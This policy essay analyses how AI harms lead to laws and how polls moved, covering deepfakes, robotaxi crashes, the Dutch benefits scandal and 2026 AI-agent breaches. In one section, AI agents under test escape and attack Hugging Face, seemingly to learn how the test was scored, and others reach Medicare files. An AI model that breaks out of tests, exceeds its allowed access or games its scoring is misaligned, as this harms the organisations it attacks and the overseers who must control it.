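In October 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had circulated AI-generated fake nude images of their classmates. A 14-year-old girl said she was one of more than 30 victims. The police struggled to investigate because they had recovered none of the images, but state legislators promised a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill that predated the incident.

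Knowing that AI caused a harm may be enough to prompt demands for new laws, even when nobody knows which company was responsible. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 cases in the AI Incident Database. In 9.4% of them, nobody knew who had built the system or who had used it, and most of these involved deepfakes. Yet such cases made up 29% of those for which the database recorded a public response. Richards and colleagues think people demanded new laws partly because the victims had no other recourse. The 29% is based on only 48 incidents, which volunteers and editors had picked from the news, so it is weak evidence about AI harms in general.

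In the same month as the Westfield case, a classmate made similar images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas. Senator Ted Cruz told her story when he introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and President Trump mentioned her in his address to Congress the following March. The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, about 19 months after both cases came to light. Nobody had died in either case. The Act makes it a crime to publish real or AI-made intimate images of someone without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

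The Act punishes the person who publishes an image and does not regulate the tool that made it. That gap became obvious around New Year 2026, when users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Grok's developer, xAI, first restricted the feature to paying users and later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

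The images were easy to attribute because they came from Grok's own account. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and British and European regulators opened investigations under existing laws. The European Union could also use a bill already in progress, the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its duties. Members of the European Parliament cited Grok when they called for a ban on "nudification" tools, and the final text prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban applies from 2 December, 11 months after the episode. That is quick for the EU, and a new bill would probably have taken much longer.

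### Two accidents with driverless cars

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, partly because its design did not account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving. But the board gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

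Arizona's governor, who had courted Uber, suspended its tests in the state eight days later. No general law followed. A US Senate bill to speed the introduction of driverless cars had already stalled, and the crash gave its opponents another argument, so the death may have helped to stop a law. Federal regulators did not order companies to report crashes involving automated driving until June 2021. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Because a person was in the driving seat, officials could treat the death as a failure of supervision.

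On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver.

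The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not showing officials the video of the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise insisted that it had shown the video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later reported that staff had tried to play the full video to officials over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. The lawyers blamed bad judgement and hostility to regulators rather than a plan to deceive. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following month.

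| | Uber, Tempe | Cruise, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | One death | One serious injury |
| **Human at the wheel** | Yes | No |
| **First official sanction** | State suspended tests after 8 days | State suspended driverless permits after 22 days |
| **Penalty for withholding information** | None | Federal fines of $1.5 million and $500,000, among others |
| **New general law as a direct result** | None | None |

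By concealing that its car had dragged a woman, Cruise gave regulators a second offence that was easier to prove. Engineers can argue for years about whether a robotaxi is safer than an average driver, but regulators could check whether the report mentioned the dragging. The omission also gave officials a reason to doubt everything else Cruise had told them. Trust was already low because San Francisco's fire department had been complaining about the company's cars for months. The concealment did not make the authorities act sooner, since Arizona suspended Uber faster.

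Two accidents are too few to show how much concealment affected the response. California officials already had a permit system they could use immediately, and the dragging was disturbing in itself, so both may also have influenced the response. The sanction applied only to Cruise. Waymo, its main competitor, kept carrying passengers in the same city because officials attributed the failure to one company rather than to driverless cars. If an AI company hid a dangerous test result, people might likewise conclude that the company was dishonest without deciding that the technology was dangerous.

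### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Netherlands took years to respond to a much larger harm. From the mid-2000s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. It often demanded that they repay the whole benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Families lost homes and jobs, and some marriages broke down.

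Since 2013 the authority had used a model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the model's output did not include the reasons for a score. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Amnesty International later described the result as discrimination by algorithm.

The model caused only part of the harm. Much of it came from a harsh law, officials who assumed guilt and courts that long upheld their decisions, and many of the wrongful accusations began before the model existed. Parents who received a demand for money could not have known that software had helped to select their family. The harm was not confined to a single day, and the families affected were scattered. The government had also called the victims fraudsters, which made other people less likely to sympathise.

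The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of parents in 2017. Lawyers, two persistent members of parliament and journalists spent several more years exposing the rest of what had happened. A parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021, about eight years after the scoring model came into use. The political penalty was heavier than in any of the cases above, although an election was already due two months later. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority and in 2023 gained a unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms.

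Similarly, Richards and colleagues found hardly any recorded responses to the many incidents in their database in which governments had harmed members of the public, including through wrongful arrests. Even tens of thousands of victims therefore do not guarantee a quick reaction if each victim seems to have a private problem with a government office.

### How far the rules reach

The chatbot and deepfake laws count heavily against the strong claim. They came 17 to 20 months after the cases that lawmakers cited, and the EU's ban came faster. But the laws are weaker evidence that legislators will act on a danger such as an AI system escaping human control.

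None of the laws would apply to a model merely because it had deceived its testers or broken into a company's network. Adam's Law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, and it excludes certain business, research and technical-assistance chatbots. When California's legislators went beyond the products in the best-known cases, they chose a related product. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* reports that they passed a four-year ban on toys containing chatbots.

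The tools in Adam's Law could still be useful for other risks. Its pre-release assessments, outside audits and incident reports also appear in laws or proposals on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. A company that has let auditors examine its chatbot will find it harder to say that auditing AI is impossible. But auditors who check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm are not looking for signs that it could copy itself to another computer, so a legislature would have to require that check separately.

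The EU amendments that banned nudification tools also postponed the AI Act's broader rules for "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027. Those rules cover systems that help to decide who receives public benefits, as the Dutch one did. Legislators therefore acted against a highly visible harm while delaying rules against one that had ruined far more lives. The Commission had proposed a delay before the Grok episode, so the ban did not cause the postponement.

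Even among chatbot harms, the new duties mostly protect people like the victims whose parents testified. Other lawsuits allege that ChatGPT encouraged a man in Connecticut to kill his mother and himself, and that it helped the gunman in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. All these cases involve the same OpenAI products, but California's default time limits and parental controls are for children.

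## The 2026 hacking incidents and public opinion

The laws on chatbots and deepfakes followed harm to particular people. In the summer of 2026, the public heard that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into the computers of real organisations during training or testing. Nobody died, and most people could not see any damage for themselves, so the incidents partly test the claim that technical failures are too abstract to move the public.

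### What the agents did

In the best-known incident, between 11 and 13 July, many agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to hack got out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* notes that neither company knew about it at first. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

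On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. News also broke in September that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports no sign that these included patient records. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) adds that agents had accessed a research organisation's private data and altered another organisation's database.

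More incidents followed in the autumn. In September, Spain's data protection agency was investigating a leak of personal data allegedly carried out by an AI agent, which Townsend (2026) describes as a possible milestone in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*. In late October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that agents had entered Anthropic's systems through another company's software. Two days later, Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, disclosed that an outside attacker had used AI agents to obtain its customers' names and email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that Perplexity,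 an AI search company, blocked an autonomous AI attacker in December, but that related attacks succeeded at two other companies.

People can learn different things from the Chainalysis attack and the Hugging Face attack. In the first, a criminal used AI agents against a company, which mainly shows that hackers have a better tool. In the second, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, which is a reason to doubt that developers can control what they build. A newspaper reader who sees "AI agents" in both headlines may not notice the difference.

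The incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, because the news came out piece by piece. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, lists 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version. Manifold sells protection against such agents and so benefits from alarm about them, but anyone can check its list against the companies' own statements.

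Attribution was still easier than in most hacking cases, because OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their systems were responsible. The incidents were also concrete in some ways, since Hugging Face was a named victim and Medicare is familiar to Australians. But an ordinary patient would have had no reason to notice anything, so the incidents were much closer to an abstract failure than to a disaster.

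### Questions that pollsters repeated

A poll can show a change in opinion only if the pollster has asked similar people the same question before. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* compares Reuters/Ipsos polls across the whole summer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows another comparison, using the earlier figures in Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). Gallup and Bentley University have repeated a similar question since 2023 (Gallup, 2026). Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that shows how opinion was already moving before the incidents.

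| Pollster | Question, as reported | Earlier answers | Latest answer | Who answered | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Is AI having a negative impact on society? | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, 17–20 September 2026 | US adults; 1,277 in September, ±3 points | The Straits Times |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | Roughly the same, August 2025 | 62%, 30 September–5 October 2026 | Registered voters | CNA |
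| Quinnipiac | Will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? | 44%, April 2025; 55%, 19–23 March 2026 | 53%, published 30 September 2026 | US adults; 1,397 in March, ±3.3 points | Newsmax; Quinnipiac University |
| Bentley-Gallup | Does AI do more harm than good? | 40%, 2023; 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 | US adults | Gallup |
| Fox News | Are you extremely or very worried about AI? | 56%, two years earlier | 63%, 12–15 December 2025 | Registered voters; 1,001 in 2025, ±3 points | Fox News |

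Someone looking for an effect of the incidents might start with the rise from 36% to 39%, which Reuters called the highest share since it began asking in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's, the margin of error for the difference between the two polls is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. A rise of 3 points could therefore be chance. One reading in any series also has to be the highest. And even if the rise was real, it could not show the effect of the first news of the Hugging Face attack, because that news came out in July and people answering in August had already had a chance to hear it. The poll could at most have caught the effect of something later, such as an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the danger of AI.

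The question about AI getting out of control is more useful because the earlier reading came 11 months before the attack and because it compares voters with voters. Registered voters often answer differently from adults in general. In a June poll of 4,531 adults by Ipsos (2026), 35% of all adults approved of President Trump's job performance, compared with 39% of registered voters. Comparing adults in one poll with voters in another could therefore suggest a four-point shift in opinion when nobody had changed their mind.

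The share of voters who thought AI could threaten humanity was therefore similar before and after the incidents, though it may have changed slightly. The June poll had a margin of error of 1.7 points for registered voters. If the polls of August 2025 and October 2026 were equally precise, the margin for the difference between them would be about 2.4 points (1.7 × √2). If their samples were smaller, a larger change could have gone undetected. But if the incidents had persuaded one voter in ten, the polls would almost certainly have shown it.

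In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026. The incidents cannot explain that rise, because it came well before the Hugging Face attack. By late September the share was 53%, slightly lower than in March. If the September sample was about the size of March's, the true change over the six months was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. The incidents could have raised the share while something else, such as people finding AI more useful, lowered it, but the figures show no sign of this.

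The Gallup series is another reason not to read too much into a rise. The share who said AI does more harm than good went up 8 points between 2025 and 2026, but that only returned it to about its 2023 level.

None of these questions measures exactly what the incidents might have changed. A person could conclude from the Hugging Face attack that companies were losing control of their agents and still expect a chatbot to be helpful at work. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found a similar split, with 57% of adults saying AI was bad for society but 50% saying it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

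### What Americans said in the autumn

Several other polls taken soon after the incidents included questions about AI. They show how worried people were at the time, but not whether the worry was new.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted between 24 and 28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The share who said AI was developing too quickly was 64% overall, 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll in May in which 71% called the pace too fast. The lower figure in September does not show that the incidents reassured people, because the two pollsters recruited people differently and may have worded the question differently.

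Answers about AI's effect on society vary even more from poll to poll. In August 2025, 47% of people told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was bad for humanity, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. Hostility appears to have fallen by 8 points since then if that figure is compared with the 39% in the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, but to have risen by 10 if it is compared with the ABC poll's 57%. Much of the gap between the two autumn 2026 polls probably comes from the answers they offered. Half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents in September said they were not sure or gave no answer, whereas nearly everyone in the ABC poll chose "good" or "bad".

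The same happens with questions about extinction. Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Among registered voters, 62% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and put humankind at risk. But only 33% of adults in the ABC poll saw a high risk of human extinction. A person can hold all three views, because a danger can be possible and worrying without being likely, so campaigners and sceptics who quote different figures may be describing the same opinions.

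In two polls, more people worried about humans misusing AI than about AI doing harm on its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents doing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but that even more worried about misuse. Quinnipiac published its result two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked a company without being instructed to, so the incidents did not make loss of control the public's main worry about AI. They may still have made that worry more common, but there is no earlier result to show whether 33% was a rise.

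The ABC poll came closest to covering the incidents. It found that 73% of adults, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Fewer saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs (65%) or increasing inequality (54%). This suggests that the public does not find hacking by AI too abstract to worry about. But people have known about hackers for decades, and many might have given the same answer a year earlier.

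Support for regulation was also very high. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September, 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, and 73% said that developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of other countries. But when the Fox News poll offered voters a similar choice in December 2025, before the incidents, eight in ten already preferred a careful approach to a race with countries like China. An incident could therefore raise support only slightly, at least on general questions. A pollster could learn more by asking about a specific bill and its likely cost.

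Many people doubted that politicians would act on these views. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In October, 57% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough or was not taking them seriously at all, and 54% said the same about Congress. Many voters were dissatisfied, but neither party had yet convinced them that it would do better.

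### Why belief and priority can move separately

Most Americans were willing to tell pollsters that AI could be a threat long before an AI agent escaped in July 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, 61% said that AI could threaten civilisation, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The October 2026 question was worded differently, so the two figures do not show a trend.

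People who tell a pollster that a risk is real will not necessarily vote on the issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack. About 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but more than nine in ten of that group (25% of all voters) did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. Only 6% of all voters did.

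It is probably too harsh to say that people don't care. People who can name only two issues will tend to name those that affect them this month. They may also see no use in worrying. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed about its September poll, mentioned the film *Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Unlike people who gave up spray cans to protect the ozone layer, he had no comparable step to take. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, which carries the interview, adds that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

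An incident can therefore make an issue more important to voters without changing what they believe. For example, 25 in every hundred voters expected extinction but ranked other issues higher. If an AI hacking incident led a third of them to put AI in their top two issues, the share of voters treating it as a priority would rise from 6% to about 14%, while the share expecting extinction would stay at 27%. A question about belief would not detect this change, or a shift from somewhat concerned to very concerned. Quinnipiac recorded levels of concern in September (38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), so it could detect the second kind of shift if it asked again.

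AI seems to have become more prominent during the campaign for the November midterm elections. In September, 69% of adults said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, and by October Reuters was describing AI as a significant campaign issue. However, voters can follow a story closely without ranking it above the price of food. The incidents may have made AI a higher priority for voters, but Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported in the last week of October that their top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war on Iran.

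### Other explanations for the worry

Fear of job losses is the most obvious alternative explanation. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers, while 60% said the same of illegal immigration. This fear was common before the incidents. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that 71% of adults were concerned in August 2025 that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In June 2026, about half feared for a job in their own household, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Fear for jobs also grew alongside hostility to AI. In the year when Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm rose 11 points, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose 14 points, to 70%.

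In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of adults opposed building a data centre in their own community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). Someone may therefore tell a pollster that AI is bad for society because of their electricity bill, without having heard of Hugging Face.

Warnings from people inside the industry are even harder to separate from the incidents, since they reached the public in the same few weeks. The Anthropic researcher resigned in early September, company leaders called for a slowdown soon afterwards, and most of the autumn polls began within days of this. The incidents may also have affected opinion partly through the warnings. Someone who ignored a report about escaped agents in July might have listened when the head of an AI company called for a slowdown in September. If the agents'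 behaviour had helped to persuade that executive, the incident and the warning both added to the person's worry, and no poll could measure how much each contributed.

No published poll seems to have asked the public about any of the 2026 hacking incidents by name. Carlson wrote in November that "everyone knows the stories" about AI agents entering other organisations' systems, which may be true of the lawyers he was writing for. A pollster could start by asking whether people had heard of the Hugging Face attack, who they thought was to blame, and whether it had changed their view of AI. But people are poor judges of what has changed their minds, so it would be better to give some respondents a short account of the attack and compare their answers with those of people who had not just read it.

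Repeating older surveys would help too. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) questioned 3,488 adults about AI between 22 and 28 June, two weeks before the attack. The survey in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. Asking either survey's questions again would measure how opinion changed over the summer much better than the two Reuters/Ipsos polls of August and September do, though it still could not separate the effect of the incidents from that of everything else that happened.

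Australia might offer a clearer comparison because of the Medicare incident, in which an AI agent entered a government system. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found in February that almost two-thirds of Australians thought AI was moving too fast, about the same share as six months earlier, and that 46% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The campaign wants stricter rules, so its choice of questions deserves scrutiny. But if the campaign asked the same questions again, and worry had risen more in Australia than in a similar country with no such breach, the Medicare incident would be a plausible reason.

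## What governments did before and after the 2026 incidents

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the European Union and three American states had already passed laws meant to prevent disasters from the most capable AI models, without waiting for one to happen. Congress still had not passed such a law by early December.

### Laws that came before the attack

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. They must test these models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The American states set their threshold at 10²⁶. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models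 exceed that threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack began. All three laws require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue reports on new models, tell the state about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Illinois was the first to also require yearly outside audits.

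The evidence behind California's law was mostly abstract. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report cited developers' own tests, which suggested that new models were getting closer to being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody had been hurt, and few people outside the field could have judged the tests, but California passed a binding law within months.

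Illinois legislators relied more on harm that had already happened. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) quotes Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state House, who said there had already been an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. He also alluded to Mythos, a model Anthropic had called too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. Didech evidently thought it would help to say that the danger was not theoretical, though he did not need a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to do so.

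These laws count heavily against the strong claim, but they are weaker evidence that governments will impose burdensome limits in advance, because they require fairly little. None of the three state laws stops a company from training a more powerful model. The Illinois House passed its bill unanimously, OpenAI endorsed it, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. The main objection that WTOP News reports came from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, which complained that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. Most of the Illinois law's duties, including audits and incident reports, do not start until 1 January 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

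The laws do set a casualty threshold, but only to define the risk that companies must assess. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of very large property damage. WTOP News reports the damage threshold as $1 million, probably in error for $1 billion, the figure in the California law on which Illinois modelled its own.

It is unclear whether such a law would have forced OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. California's law counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The law's clause on deception requires no injury, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers what the agents did.

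### The response in the United States

The table lists the main American steps after the attack and labels each by what it obliges anyone to do.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Bill |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley sends OpenAI 16 questions about the attack | Inquiry |
| 9 September | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent auditors | Binding law |
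| 9 September | Two House members announce the Stop Rogue AI Act | Bill |
| 10 September | Reports appear of a bipartisan Senate safety bill | Draft bill |
| 29 September | Six technology executives sign an accord with President Trump | Voluntary promise |
| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission investigation | Inquiry |
| 3 November | Local voters oppose data centres in 40 of 41 contests | Mostly binding local rules |
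| November | House members launch the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Group without legal powers |

Some of the bills were clearly a response to the attack. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of AI systems launching a cyberattack without any human noticing. Their bill would have a federal standards agency develop ways to find and control AI agents. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way of shutting their systems down, appeared three days after OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable attackers.

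Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had already introduced a bill in 2025 to make the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. After the attacks they pressed for a vote, acting as what Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs. They wrote in a letter that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

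The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed House bill, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN says the bill's sponsors introduced it in July, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says June, so the bill may predate the attack. The most restrictive bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

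California's two laws were binding, but legislators had introduced both in early 2025, so the attack did not prompt them, though it may have made it easier for Newsom to sign them. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Their deadlines are 2028 and 2029. LaCasse points out in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that neither law includes the kill switch from the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

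Hawley opened his inquiry in direct response, calling OpenAI's test "reckless" and giving the company until 1 October to answer. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Axios reported in September that the FTC investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

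The White House preferred voluntary measures. It had already set up a voluntary framework for frontier models and shared the details with a few companies but not the public. The accord of 29 September committed six companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Trump has encouraged this kind of "self-policing". A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

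### Whether a resignation did what the attacks had not

A warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, went viral in September and drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The article credits his post with uniting three senators behind one bill after a decade of hearings had failed.

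The three senators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in Semafor, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. According to LaCasse, people with knowledge of the negotiations told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill.

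Work on the bill began before the resignation. CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that Thune said in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cites aides who said it built on legislation that he and Klobuchar had got through a committee in the previous Congress. Gold's sources may have meant, more plausibly, that the resignation persuaded the senators to hurry.

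Coxon got a broader reaction than earlier insiders had. CNA notes that his warning drew in lawmakers who rarely take part in debates about AI. Geoffrey Hinton warned about the technology after leaving Google in 2023, and Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's approach to safety when he left in 2024, but neither provoked a comparable response in Congress. One difference is that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, which made it easier to believe a warning that companies might lose control of their AI.

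Several other things had changed too. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. OpenAI began lobbying for mandatory national rules the same week, and an election was two months away. Congress is normally away for most of August, so legislators had little time to react to the July attack before they heard about Coxon. The attacks and the warning probably reinforced each other, and one episode is not enough to tell which mattered more.

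Neither led to a federal law. The day after Gold's first report, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election.

The negotiators largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a draft under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable care and could send government auditors to test their products. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee responsible, opposed overriding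 the states if the federal standard was weak. A federal law passed in response to the attacks could therefore have weakened the binding rules that California, New York and Illinois already had.

### The case for restraint

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, argues that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. He thinks warnings of human extinction are overstated, and that companies that want to slow down are free to do so without a government order.

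Trump argues that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and he expects AI and data centres to do more for the economy than oil or the internet did. He has called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax". Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, rejects the word "hoax" but still wants the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law.

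The argument about China is most persuasive against a pause that only one country observes. It is weaker against a duty to report incidents, which would slow a company very little. Thune, from Johnson's party, told reporters that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the race.

Trump is right that officials already have some powers, as the states' lawsuits against OpenAI show. But a hacking charge normally requires proof that someone meant to break in, and nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for a danger to human existence (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

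A worse incident might not weaken any of these arguments. If Chinese hackers used AI to attack an American power grid, Johnson would have another reason to want American companies to stay ahead.

### Responses abroad

Britain and Australia did not move quickly either, although losing a race with China should matter less to countries without leading AI companies of their own. A British government update on AI on 7 September listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Australia, where an OpenAI agent had reached non-public Medicare files, has a parliamentary inquiry, which can recommend a law but cannot oblige a company to do anything. These governments may doubt that they could control American developers, or fear that companies would withhold their products.

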